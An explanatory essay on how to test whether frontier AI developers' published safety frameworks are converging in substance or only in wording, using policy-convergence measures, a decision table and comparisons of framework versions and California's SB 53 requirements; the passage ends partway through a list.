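# How to tell real from superficial convergence in the safety frameworks of frontier AI developers

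## What AI safety frameworks are and why their similarity is disputed

A frontier AI safety framework is a document in which an AI company sets out how it will assess and limit severe risks from its most capable models, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon or attack critical infrastructure. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's the Frontier Safety Framework. Researchers often call these documents "frontier safety policies". Twelve companies had published one by December 2025.

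Most of the twelve documents describe tests for dangerous abilities, safeguards that depend on the results, and circumstances in which the company would hold a model back. Researchers disagree about what this similarity means. Some think the industry is settling on a common standard of conduct, while others think companies are adopting a common vocabulary because outsiders expect it, and that their actual plans remain different or vague.

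### The if-then rule

The main rule in most frameworks is conditional. If a model proves to have a particular dangerous ability, the developer must have a particular safeguard in place, and must halt release or further development until it does.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two capability thresholds, called High and Critical. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reproduces the definitions in its comparison *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). In biology and chemistry, a model reaches High when it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat. It reaches Critical when it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or when it can carry out the whole synthesis of a threat without human intervention. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model at High until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. It also requires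 safeguards during development for a model at Critical, whether or not it plans a release. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decision.

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported preliminary evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) while it strengthened its safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). During the pause, OpenAI was preparing a new version of its framework.

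An example in METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) shows why a framework needs separate rules for release and for development. Suppose a model could guide a would-be terrorist through the laboratory work for a bioweapon. The developer needs restrictions reliable enough that no user can get that help. It also needs security good enough to keep thieves from the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because anyone with a copy can run it without the restrictions. If the restrictions aren't reliable, the developer can refrain from deploying the model, and METR would have it refrain from internal use too. But not releasing the model doesn't prevent theft, because the weights exist as soon as training ends. If security is inadequate, METR advises the developer to secure the weights as far as possible and build no more models with such abilities until its security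 is good enough.

Around the central rule sit provisions that are supposed to make it work. METR sorts the contents of the twelve frameworks into nine types, each of which it found in at least seven of them:

- capability thresholds
- security for model weights
- safeguards on deployed models
- conditions for halting deployment
- conditions for halting development
- testing thorough enough not to understate what a model can do
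- a timetable for tests
- accountability, through oversight inside or outside the company
- a procedure for updating the framework

### From one proposal to twelve documents

METR, then called ARC Evals, developed the idea in 2023 in consultation with several parties. Anthropic (2023) published the first policy on 19 September that year, and METR posted its own general account a week later. Anthropic wrote in *Responsible Capability Scaling* that perhaps the policy's most notable feature was a commitment to pause scaling or delay deployment whenever the company's ability to build larger models outran its ability to follow its own safety procedures. It added that it would like every frontier developer to adopt such a policy.

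In 2023 METR recommended five components: limits, protections, evaluation, response and accountability. The nine types of common element it listed in 2025 mostly subdivide those five. For example, protections became weight security and deployment safeguards, and response became the two halting conditions. METR therefore wrote the template and advised on its early use, and it also counts the elements that the frameworks share. This doesn't invalidate the count, but it makes some of the shared headings less surprising.

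In May 2024, at the AI Seoul Summit hosted by Britain and South Korea, sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The signatories listed in Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral AI, G42, Naver, Samsung and Zhipu AI. The companies promised to publish frameworks explaining how they would measure the risks of their models. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not mitigate, as Total Telecom's *UK puts AI safety in the spotlight at the AI Seoul Summit* reported. Four more companies joined later, and the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records additions to the list in February 2025.

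Not all twenty signatories published a framework. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of the documents, lists six that had not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices without writing a framework for severe risks, and Samsung had published one for AI that runs on its devices. That leaves the twelve publishers. Anyone who studies only the published frameworks is therefore looking only at companies that did the easiest part of what they promised, which was to publish.

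The count of twelve is from December 2025. Several of those companies have since revised their frameworks or published additional documents. METR's *Published company policies* lists Anthropic's policy at version 3.4, the ninth version since 2023. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to explain how its practices fit new legal requirements in California and the European Union.

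### Ceremonial adoption

The word "ceremonial", for similarity in form only, comes from the sociology of organisations. *Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977) proposed that modern organisations have so much formal structure, meaning the departments, positions, programmes and policies they have on paper, partly because society comes to regard certain structures as proper. An organisation that adopts these structures gains legitimacy and resources whether or not they make its work more effective. For example, a company sets up a research and development unit partly because serious companies have one. The usual explanation was that structure coordinates work, but field research kept finding organisations that broke their own rules and left decisions unimplemented.

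Structures adopted for this reason may fit the work badly. Close inspection would expose the misfit, so the organisation "decouples" the structure from the work. It keeps the structure, lets daily activity follow practical needs, and checks as little as it can. Meyer and Rowan's examples include hospitals that try to ignore information on cure rates. They concluded that organisations in one industry tend to have similar formal structures but "may show much diversity in actual practice", a finding that bears directly on safety frameworks.

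Meyer and Rowan thought some organisations were more prone to decoupling than others. Customers and governments can inspect a car, and a bad one discredits its maker. A school's product is much harder to appraise, so outsiders judge the school by whether it has the right courses and certificates. Protection from rare catastrophes is probably more like schooling than carmaking in this respect, since a year without a disaster is little evidence of how good anyone's safeguards are. Decoupling does not imply deceit, because in Meyer and Rowan's account people inside the organisation usually act in good faith and work hard to make things work.

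In *The iron cage revisited* (1983, reprinted in 2000), Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell distinguished three pressures that make organisations in the same field grow alike. Coercive pressure comes from governments and others on whom an organisation depends. Mimetic pressure leads organisations to copy others when nobody is sure what works. Normative pressure comes from professions, whose members share training and carry the same ideas from one employer to the next.

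Each pressure has a plausible counterpart among AI developers. The laws that OpenAI's second document responds to are a coercive pressure. A company with no framework, and little settled science to base one on, has an obvious model in its competitors' documents. METR's advice and the list of recommended components from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, are normative pressures. All three would make the documents more alike even if no developer changed what it does. Both sides of the dispute should therefore expect similar text, so finding it doesn't show which side is right.

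### Two kinds of gap

Meyer and Rowan were concerned with the gap between policy and practice. Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, argue that a gap between means and ends has become more common and more consequential. In this case, the organisation carries out its policy, but nobody can tell whether the policy achieves its purpose. Bromley and Powell expect such an organisation to develop more complex internal structures, reform itself perpetually, and shift resources away from its core goals.

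Safety frameworks can fail in either way. There is a gap between policy and practice if a developer promises a test before every release but skips it. If it runs every promised test but the tests cannot detect the danger, the gap is between means and ends. METR acknowledged the second problem at the outset, writing in 2023 that the science of such evaluations was very new and that nobody could be sure of building measures that catch early warning signs without constant false alarms. Anthropic's policy has had nine versions in under three years, which might be perpetual reform in Bromley and Powell's sense or a company learning from experience, and the number of revisions alone does not show which.

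### Plans that companies announced and did not carry out

Share buybacks make it possible to compare a company's plans directly with what it does. The board approves the purchase of a stated number of the company's own shares. Investors tend to welcome the news, and the share price usually rises. But the plan sets no date for the purchases, and management can buy only some of the shares or none.

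In *Decoupling Policy from Practice*, Westphal and Zajac (2001) studied large US corporations over six years in the late 1980s and early 1990s, when shareholders were pressing managers to show restraint. They compared how many shares companies said they would buy back with how many they bought in the following five years. They also scored each company's shortfall on earlier plans from zero (it bought every share) to one (it bought none), and the average was 0.57. Companies carried out less of a plan when the chief executive had more power over the board, and when they shared directors with companies that had let their own plans lapse. The effect of shared directors was stronger under a powerful chief executive. Westphal and Zajac argue that executives learn from such contacts that a company can announce a plan and not carry it out.

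An earlier study by the same two researchers, *Substance and Symbolism in CEOs' Long-Term Incentive Plans* (Westphal and Zajac, 1994), examined 570 large US corporations over two decades. Long-term incentive plans tie executives' pay to results over several years, and a substantial number of companies adopted one but used it little or not at all. Early adopters were more likely to intend to use their plans, while later adopters were more likely to be seeking legitimacy. Whether safety frameworks spread in the same way is an open question, but the finding is a reason to examine the first few frameworks separately from those that followed the Seoul pledge.

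The buyback gap also narrowed after a change in disclosure rules. From January 2004, the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the stock market, required companies to disclose in their regular filings how many shares they had bought in the past quarter. *The Effect of Enhanced Disclosure on Open Market Stock Repurchases* (2007) follows 365 programmes announced in 2004 and finds that companies were more likely to complete announced buybacks than before the rule took effect.

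None of this justifies guessing at motives. *Faking it or muddling through?* (Crilly, Zollo and Hansen, 2012) drew on 359 interviews in and around 17 multinational corporations and found that companies under identical pressure separated policy from practice in different ways and for different reasons. Where no one coordinated the response across the firm, the gap between policy and practice was sometimes deliberate and sometimes unplanned. A developer that misses its own commitment may have intended to, or its safety and product teams may never have agreed on what the commitment meant.

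### Two readings of the shared vocabulary

The hopeful reading rests partly on a 2023 forecast by METR that has held up fairly well. METR thought it realistic that more than one developer would adopt a reasonably strong policy within months. Outsiders would then compare and criticise the policies while developers gained practice in following them, and the tested practices would eventually feed into standards, audits and law. Several developers have since adopted policies, outsiders compare them, and California and the European Union now have rules on what a framework should cover. On this reading, common headings are useful even where the contents differ, because they make it easier for critics to compare companies' clauses and ask why one is weaker than another. Weak frameworks are also consistent with METR's view, since it expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient and offered them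 as a first step. Some of the promises, such as pausing a company's largest planned training run, would be expensive to keep.

Sceptics answer that publishing a framework demands little of a company until a clause applies, and the company usually decides whether it does. In its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, credits Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI with fuller frameworks than before but still judges that they have "weak teeth". The fuller versions sometimes lack numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits and clarity about who decides. They also appeared as legal deadlines approached, which is consistent with coercive pressure.

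Four major developers had also made an earlier voluntary pledge, at the Bletchley summit in November 2023, to open their systems to testing before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024). Six months is a short time to judge a new arrangement, but the case shows that developers can sign a pledge well before they act on it.

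The dispute is about as old as the frameworks. *Responsible Scaling Policies* (elifland, 2023), a topic page on the forum LessWrong, lists both "RSPs are pauses done right" and "Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong". The two sides can agree on how many headings the frameworks share, but they disagree about whether the clauses under those headings call for the same actions, and whether a company will take those actions when they become costly.

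### Why regulators and rivals need to know

If the similarity between frameworks reflects a real standard, the regulator's job is fairly easy. Most developers already do roughly what the law would ask, so the law can write existing practice down and make the laggards follow. If the similarity is ceremonial, the same law would make the existing habit of publishing mandatory without changing what developers do. The buyback case suggests it would be better to require companies to report regularly what they have done under their plans. That would help only where practice falls short of policy. Where developers keep their promises but the tests themselves are poor, more disclosure would mostly document poor testing, and the regulator would do better to pay for research on evaluation.

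A developer has to decide whether to keep its own commitment to halt when its rivals might not keep theirs. METR worried from the start that cautious companies would slow down while incautious ones rushed ahead, so it suggested an escape clause for extreme cases. A developer that has exhausted every other way of preventing unacceptable risks from its competitors may continue, provided it tells its employees, its board and the state authorities that its own scaling is no longer safe. To decide whether to use such a clause, a developer has to judge whether its rivals' commitments are sincere. Wrongly doubting them may lead it to abandon a pause that the others would have matched, while wrongly trusting them leaves it waiting alone as less careful companies move ahead.

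## Deciding in advance what would count as convergence

An analyst who reads the frameworks before deciding what counts as convergence will probably find some, since any two frameworks are alike in some respects. Political scientists face the same problem when they compare national policies. Holzinger's *Methodological Pitfalls of Convergence Analysis* (2006) took data on forty environmental policies in 24 countries and varied only how it rated two countries that both lacked a given policy. When such pairs were rated as dissimilar, the data showed strong convergence, with similarity rising from 3 per cent of the possible maximum in 1970 to 65 per cent in 2000. When they were rated as similar, the data showed slight divergence, from 82 per cent to 74 per cent.

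The safeguard is to write down the test before opening the documents. It should state which features the analyst will compare, between which dates and on what scale, and which results would count against convergence.

### What can converge

Knill (2005) defines policy convergence as any increase in the similarity of one or more characteristics of a policy across a given set of jurisdictions over a given period. The definition fits safety frameworks if we substitute companies for jurisdictions. It requires a comparison between at least two dates, so the twelve frameworks of December 2025 cannot show convergence on their own, however alike they are. It also covers convergence from any cause. Companies may copy one another, or they may reach similar rules separately because they face the same problem.

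The choice of which characteristics to compare matters more. *What Is Policy Convergence and What Causes It?* (Bennett, 1991) lists five things that can converge: a policy's goals, its content, its instruments, its outcomes, and the style or process by which governments make it. In a safety framework, the goal might be to keep a model from helping someone build a biological weapon. The content is the set of clauses, the instruments are tests, access controls and halts, and the outcome is whether the danger falls. Comparing goals reveals little, because no developer publishes a framework that supports biological weapons. Outcomes are nearly impossible to measure when the harm is a rare catastrophe, and the dispute is not about style, which here means how a company writes its rules. That leaves content and instruments, together with what companies do about them.

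Holzinger and Knill, in *Theoretical framework*, distinguish three levels of policy content: whether a policy exists at all, which instrument it uses, and the instrument's setting, such as the level of a tax or an emission limit. They expected the most convergence on presence and the least on settings. Two countries can match on presence just by responding to the same problem, but to match on settings they need the same policy, a similar instrument and a similar setting. The environmental data support this. For the 1990s, Holzinger's index of convergence is 0.51 for presence, 0.36 for instruments and 0.18 for settings. A count of shared headings is therefore the measure most likely to find convergence among safety frameworks, and finding it there is only weak evidence of convergence on instruments or settings.

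The level of detail at which policies are compared can also change the answer. Houlihan, in *Sport policy convergence*, imagines three countries whose spending per head on youth sport has drawn closer over ten years. The money once came from the education budget in all three, but now comes from welfare in one, the sport ministry in another and education in the third. The countries have converged on how much they spend but diverged in how they provide it. Similarly, two developers may both promise to halt, while one leaves the decision to its chief executive and the other to its board. The analyst has to decide beforehand whether that difference counts against convergence.

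### Falling spread, catching up and approach to a model

Suppose an analyst scores each developer's halt commitment from 0 (no commitment) to 4 (firm, precise and without exceptions). Let xᵢ(t) be the score of developer i at date t, N the number of developers, and x̄(t) their average score.

Sigma-convergence is a fall in spread, which analysts usually measure by the standard deviation:

σ(t) = √[ Σ (xᵢ(t) − x̄(t))² / N ]

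The scores have converged if σ is smaller at the later date. In *Degree and direction of environmental policy convergence*, Knill, Sommerer and Holzinger instead use the coefficient of variation, σ(t) divided by x̄(t). Dividing by the average makes limits in different units comparable, such as grams per kilometre and milligrams per litre. This is unnecessary for scores that already share a scale, and it can mislead, as the example further down shows.

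Beta-convergence means that laggards catch up with leaders. The analyst regresses each developer's change on its starting score:

xᵢ(t₂) − xᵢ(t₁) = c + b·xᵢ(t₁) + eᵢ

Here c is a constant and eᵢ is the error. If higher scores mean stronger commitments, a negative b indicates catching up, because developers that started low gained more than those that started high. (Knill and colleagues report catching up as a positive coefficient.) This interpretation needs some caution because a developer at 4 cannot rise and one at 0 cannot fall, so even random changes tend to produce a negative b.

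Delta-convergence is a shrinking distance from a chosen model, such as the strictest policy in the group. With the model's score as m, the average distance is:

D(t) = Σ |m − xᵢ(t)| / N

There is also gamma-convergence, which concerns changes in rank. It uses p, the number of pairs that keep their order between the two dates, and q, the number that swap:

γ = (p − q) / (p + q)

A value of 1 means that no developer has overtaken another, and lower values mean more changes in rank. The measure can show whether early leaders on safety have kept their place, but not how alike the frameworks are.

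The types of convergence that Heichel, Pape and Sommerer (2005) discuss in *Is there convergence in convergence research?* do not reliably agree. During the 1990s, for example, countries with lax limits on lead in petrol tightened them faster than strict countries did, and many countries changed rank, yet the coefficient of variation rose sharply. Economists have had the same trouble with national incomes, and Smith (2024), surveying that research, concludes that the various measures capture different things. An analyst of safety frameworks should therefore name one type as the main test. Sigma-convergence is the natural choice, because the dispute is about whether the documents are becoming alike.

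### Why the level matters as well as the spread

The spread can fall because weak commitments became stronger or because strong ones became weaker, so Holzinger and Knill (2005), in *Causes and conditions of cross-national policy convergence*, pair the standard deviation with the mean. A fall in spread is convergence at the top if the mean rises and convergence at the bottom if the mean falls. The mean can also change while the spread stays the same. If every developer weakened its halt commitment by one point, every framework would be worse, but there would be no convergence.

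In an invented example with four developers, either the weaker developers strengthen their commitments or the stronger ones abandon theirs. The other statistics can easily miss the difference between these two futures.

| | Start | Levelling up | Levelling down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores | 4, 3, 1, 0 | 4, 4, 3, 3 | 1, 1, 0, 0 |
| Mean | 2.0 | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| Standard deviation | 1.58 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
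| Coefficient of variation | 0.79 | 0.14 | 1.00 |
| Slope b (catching up) | – | −0.7 | −0.7 |
| Average distance from a fixed model of 4 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| Average distance from the current leader | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The standard deviation and the slope are identical in the two futures. So is the distance from the current leader, because in the second future the leader has come down to meet the rest. Only the mean and the distance from a fixed model differ. When the developers level down, the coefficient of variation rises because the average it divides by has fallen sharply, which wrongly suggests divergence. For commitment strength, the analyst should therefore report the mean and the standard deviation together, and should fix any model at the outset so that it cannot weaken along with the companies' commitments.

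### Counting rules that can reverse a result

The analyst first needs a rule for missing clauses. Holzinger argues for rating two countries as dissimilar when neither has a policy. That makes sense when recording whether frameworks contain an element, because the question is whether companies are coming to share something. When measuring the strength of a commitment, however, the analyst can score a developer that has promised nothing as zero. This would not work for a limit on zinc, because having no limit is not equivalent to a limit of any particular size.

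Scoring absence as zero also prevents late adopters from distorting the average. Between 1970 and 2000, the average limit on coliform bacteria in bathing water rose from 1,000 to 8,000 per 100 millilitres, mostly because other countries adopted their first limits, many of them laxer than the original two. Only Finland and Sweden had relaxed existing limits, so the rise did not reflect a general race to the bottom. Similarly, if an analyst averages only the frameworks that contain a clause, a company that adopts a weak one for the first time lowers the mean. If the analyst follows a fixed list of companies and scores absence as zero, the same adoption correctly raises the mean.

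A single outlier can determine whether a group appears to converge, even in a group larger than the twelve developers that have published frameworks. Among 17 countries that limited the sulphur content of gas oil, the coefficient of variation rose from 0.77 to 0.98 during the 1990s. When Holzinger excluded Bulgaria, it fell from 0.49 to 0.18 over the same period. One precaution is to repeat the calculation with each developer left out in turn and report whether the verdict changes. Another is to measure the similarity of every pair of developers, 66 pairs for twelve companies, and take the average. Holzinger prefers this pairwise method because it is less sensitive to outliers and also works for yes-or-no data.

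Convergence on any one feature also has a limit. Once every company has a capability threshold, the share of companies with one cannot rise any further, so a flat line after that date does not mean that progress has stalled.

### Four measures to keep apart

Safety frameworks call for four separate measurements, two of which correspond roughly to layers in the environmental research.

**Shared wording** is the amount of text that recurs in two frameworks. It is good evidence of copying or a common source, but weak evidence that the companies have committed to the same conduct, since a copied sentence may be followed by a different exception in each framework.

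**Presence** records whether a framework contains a type of provision. The usual summary is the adoption rate, the share of companies that have the provision. Knill and colleagues report that the average adoption rate in the environmental data rose from 11 per cent in 1970 to 78 per cent in 2000. But the settings of the same policies converged only modestly, and only in the 1990s.

**Commitment strength** is how firmly and precisely the clause binds the developer, and it covers roughly what the environmental researchers call instruments and settings. The analyst has to compare triggers and required actions as well as total scores, because a firm promise to stop deployment and an equally firm promise to stop development would earn the same score.

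**Implementation** is what the developer did. For any one clause it can be a simple fraction:

implementation = occasions on which the developer did what the clause requires ÷ occasions on which the clause applied

If the clause has never applied, the denominator is zero and the fraction is undefined. Scheduled duties, such as a report every six months, produce evidence quickly, but a promise to halt when a model reaches a dangerous capability may produce none for years.

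Written rules are a poor guide to implementation, so it needs to be measured separately. Knill, Holzinger and Arts, in *Conclusion*, found no race to the bottom in environmental standards but warned that there might be one in enforcement, because a lagging country improves its reputation by adopting a strict standard and protects its industry by not applying it. They therefore advise researchers to combine studies of convergence with studies of implementation. AI developers have a similar incentive to adopt strict rules without applying them. Even perfect implementation would not show that the required tests and safeguards work.

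### A working decision table

The table below turns the four measurements into a verdict. It is a new working rule, not an established test, and borrows only the pairing of spread with mean from the policy literature. The analyst applies it to one type of clause at a time, since frameworks may converge on security for model weights and diverge on halting. The first row that fits, reading from the top, gives the verdict.

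| Shared wording | Presence | Commitment strength | Implementation | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does not rise | Does not rise | Spread does not fall | Any | No convergence |
| Any | Any | Spread and mean both fall | Any | Downward convergence |
| Any | Any | Spread does not fall, or clauses have different or unspecified triggers or actions | Any | Ceremonial convergence |
| Any | Any | Spread falls, mean holds or rises, and clauses require the same observable action under the same conditions | At least one developer reached the trigger and did not act | Ceremonial convergence |
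| Any | Any | As in the row above | Fewer than two developers have reached the trigger, or the public evidence does not show what they did | Cannot be determined |
| Any | Any | As in the row above | At least two developers reached the trigger, and all that did so acted | Substantive convergence |

The documents alone can establish the first three verdicts but not substantive convergence. This is deliberate, and it will leave many clauses in the fifth row. The minimum is two developers because one company's conduct, such as OpenAI's pause in the summer of 2026, cannot show that companies behave alike.

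If a trigger is so vague that nobody outside the company could tell whether a model has reached it, the clause counts as "unspecified" and the verdict is ceremonial. Putting such clauses in the fifth row would let a developer get the more lenient verdict by writing vague triggers.

Some of the cut-offs are debatable. A single failure to act makes the verdict "ceremonial", which is harsh on the developers that kept their word, so the analyst should publish, with the verdict, how many developers acted. The mean can also hold steady because weak commitments rose and strong ones fell by the same amount. This does not count as downward convergence under the rule, but anyone who relied on the strongest commitments is worse off, so the analyst should publish the individual scores with the average. "No convergence" covers both companies that were already alike at the first date and companies that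 remain far apart, and the analyst can tell them apart by the level and spread.

### Hard cases

Suppose several developers make the same weak promise and keep it. If they promise to "consider" outside testing, the convergence is ceremonial, because an outsider cannot observe whether they considered it. If they promise to publish a one-page summary of test results after each release, and all of them do so, the convergence is substantive but slight, perhaps 1 on the scale of 4. A regulator would want to distinguish developers that kept a modest promise from those that broke an ambitious one, so the two cases should get different verdicts, though this may seem generous to the companies.

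In the opposite case, a developer lets outside experts test every model before release, but its framework never mentions this testing, so its written commitment scores zero. If all its rivals do the same, the developers have converged in practice but not in their frameworks, and the analyst should record both facts. The testing may protect the public better than many written promises do. But zero is still the right score for written commitment, because the company can stop the testing without breaking a promise or issuing a revision that outsiders would notice.

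Identical wording is harder to judge. Two developers might each promise not to release a model that gives novices "meaningful help" with a biological weapon. The first measures that help against what a novice could find with a search engine, and the second against what existing public models already provide. As public models improve, the second developer's trigger becomes harder to reach, so the first might have to withhold a new model that the second could release. The wording is the same and the strength scores may well be equal, but the requirements differ, so the verdict is "ceremonial". To catch such cases, the analyst can write a few imaginary test results before reading the frameworks, then ask what each developer would have to do about them. The developers' published test reports often show how they interpret the wording. If neither has disclosed its interpretation, the trigger is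 "unspecified".

The same exercise helps when two clauses share no wording. One framework may forbid release until the model's weights are secure against organised criminals. Another may require a certificate from the security chief before release, which can be issued only if the weights meet that same standard. Every imaginary test result leads to the same act under both clauses, so they can qualify as substantive convergence if both companies follow them. This is why "any" appears so often in the table's first column. But almost any two clauses become equivalent if the description is general enough, such as "takes security seriously". Two acts should count as the same only if an outsider could use the same observation to settle whether either company had complied, such as whether the model went on sale before the weights met the standard.

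## Choosing which documents and versions to compare

An analyst comparing safety frameworks has to decide which companies to include and which documents and versions to read for each. These choices can change the result more than anything the companies do, so the written test should include them.

### Which companies to include

METR's comparison of frameworks has kept the same title while its sample has grown from three frameworks in the November 2024 edition (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) to twelve in the December 2025 edition. A provision that only those three companies had would appear in every framework in the first edition but only a quarter of those in the second, although no company had dropped it. Anyone who read the two editions as a time series would mistake this change in the sample for divergence.

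The choice of companies also affects the adoption rate at a single date. Suppose a provision appears in seven of the twelve frameworks, a rate of 58 per cent. METR's index lists eight more companies that signed the Seoul commitments without publishing a framework for severe risks. If they count as lacking the provision, the rate falls to 35 per cent. Among the five developers that the Future of Life Institute credited with fuller frameworks (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI), the rate could be anywhere from zero to 100 per cent, because the seven frameworks with the provision could include all five of theirs or none.

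Which companies to compare depends on the question. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examines what the published frameworks commit companies to, so it grades the twelve companies that had published one, using 65 weighted criteria. A claim about the whole industry needs to cover at least the twenty signatories, and even they are a self-selected group. DeepSeek, one of China's leading developers, does not appear in METR's index.

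An analyst interested only in the most capable models needs to choose developers by a rule that does not depend on what they have published. One such rule is the threshold in California's law, whose main duties fall on companies that have annual revenue above $500 million and have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Companies rarely disclose how much computing they use, so the analyst would have to rely on outside estimates, but nobody could adjust the rule afterwards to suit the result.

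For most purposes, the analyst can use both lists by scoring all twenty signatories and then repeating the calculation for only the most capable developers. Text comparison can cover only companies that have published a framework.

### Which document speaks for a company

Anthropic and OpenAI each have two frameworks, one voluntary and one written for regulators. Anthropic published its regulatory framework, the Frontier Compliance Framework, on 19 December 2025. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) described Anthropic as the first major developer to detail such a plan. OpenAI published its regulatory framework in May 2026.

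| Document | Main risks covered | Legal role |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | Voluntary |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; loss of control | Framework required by California; public summary of its EU framework |
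| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by misaligned AI, automated research | Voluntary |
| Anthropic, Frontier Compliance Framework | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; sabotage and loss of control | Framework required by California; also serves other regulations |

The choice of document can change whether a developer is coded "yes" or "no" for covering a risk. OpenAI's legal document includes harmful manipulation, such as using a model to interfere in elections, as a risk category, but its voluntary document does not include it as a tracked category. A "yes" based on the legal document would also overstate the coverage, because OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes the company's approach to manipulation as exploratory.

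For biology and chemistry, Tiers 2 and 3 of OpenAI's legal document are the High and Critical thresholds of its voluntary one, renamed but worded almost identically. A text comparison that treated every document as the work of a separate author would count OpenAI's heavy reuse of its own wording as copying between authors.

The definitions of harm differ more, and the same phrase can cover very different amounts of harm in two documents from one company. OpenAI's legal document covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of property damage in a single incident, while its Preparedness Framework covers thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses "catastrophic risk" for dangers such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems, and leaves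 statutory definitions to separate documents.

The compliance documents carry most of the legal force. California's law requires a large developer to follow the framework it publishes under that law or face fines. Anthropic argued that the law would stop companies from quietly abandoning their commitments. That protection is weaker for a promise that appears only in a company's voluntary policy. OpenAI likewise uses the Preparedness Framework for practices that go beyond current legal requirements, which may include the ones that matter most to a sceptic.

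The analyst should code each developer's voluntary and legal documents and keep the results in separate columns. The voluntary documents are better evidence of what developers choose to promise, while the legal documents are better evidence of what a regulator can hold them to. Comparing Anthropic's voluntary policy with OpenAI's legal document would mix the two kinds of evidence, and any difference might come from the documents' different purposes.

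### Which version

The table lists the latest identifiable versions as of 5 December 2026. The last column gives the most recent month with evidence that the version was in use.

| Developer | Document | Version and date | Evidence from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | 3.4, 8 July 2026 | November 2026 |
| Anthropic | Frontier Compliance Framework | First version, 19 December 2025 | December 2025 |
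| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | 2, 15 April 2025 | November 2026 |
| OpenAI | Frontier Governance Framework | First version, 28 May 2026 | May 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | 3.1, 17 April 2026 | July 2026 |
| Meta | Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework | 2.1, October 2026 | November 2026 |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework | Revised by December 2025 | December 2025 |
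| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework | No revision listed | December 2025 |
| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework | No revision listed | December 2025 |
| Nvidia | Frontier AI Risk Assessment | No revision listed | December 2025 |
| Cohere | Secure AI Frontier Model Framework | No revision listed | December 2025 |
| G42 | Frontier AI Safety Framework | No revision listed | December 2025 |
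| Naver | AI Safety Framework | No revision listed | December 2025 |
| Magic | AGI Readiness Policy | No revision listed | December 2025 |

The last eight rows are based on METR's index, which is almost a year old. California's law took effect the month after, so some of these companies may well have published something since. Anyone using the table should check their websites first.

The entries dated November 2026 come from the references in *The Conscience Fallacy* (Singhal, 2026), a paper on responsibility for AI failures. A citation proves that a version existed, but not that it was the newest. The paper cites version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework seven months after the company had replaced it. The version listed for OpenAI's Preparedness Framework in particular may not be the newest, since OpenAI was preparing a new one in the summer.

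Singhal's slip is easy to make. According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the update, the company issued a press release for every version except 3.1. It instead added a note to its September 2025 post about version 3.0 (Google DeepMind, 2025). The company's web page *The Frontier Safety Framework* lists all four versions with their dates, and such a list is a better source than an announcement.

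Titles are unreliable too. Meta's document was called the Frontier AI Framework in February 2025. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) introduced version 2 in April 2026 as the Advanced AI Scaling Framework, and by October the document had a third name. The version numbers continue across the name changes, so the analyst should treat the three as one series. Conversely, Microsoft and OpenAI have separate documents that are both called the Frontier Governance Framework.

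The versions compared should all have been in force on the same day. On 1 April 2026, the current versions were Anthropic's 3.0, Google DeepMind's 3.0 and Meta's 1.1. A month later they were Anthropic's 3.2, Google DeepMind's 3.1 and Meta's 2. Anthropic issued two versions that April, so a month and year would not show which version was used. The analyst should record the exact date and save a copy of each document, since companies can replace a file without changing its web address.

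### What the laws and pledges require

Two frameworks may share a passage because both companies were responding to the same legal requirement. An analyst who does not know the requirement could wrongly conclude that one company copied the other.

**California's SB 53**, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law on 29 September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. A large developer's framework must describe how the company approaches ten matters:

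- using national and international standards and industry best practice
- setting and assessing capability thresholds
- applying safeguards in response to those assessments
- reviewing the assessments and safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company
- using third parties to assess risks and safeguards
- updating the framework
- securing unreleased model weights
- identifying and responding to critical safety incidents
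- making sure, through internal governance, that staff carry out these processes
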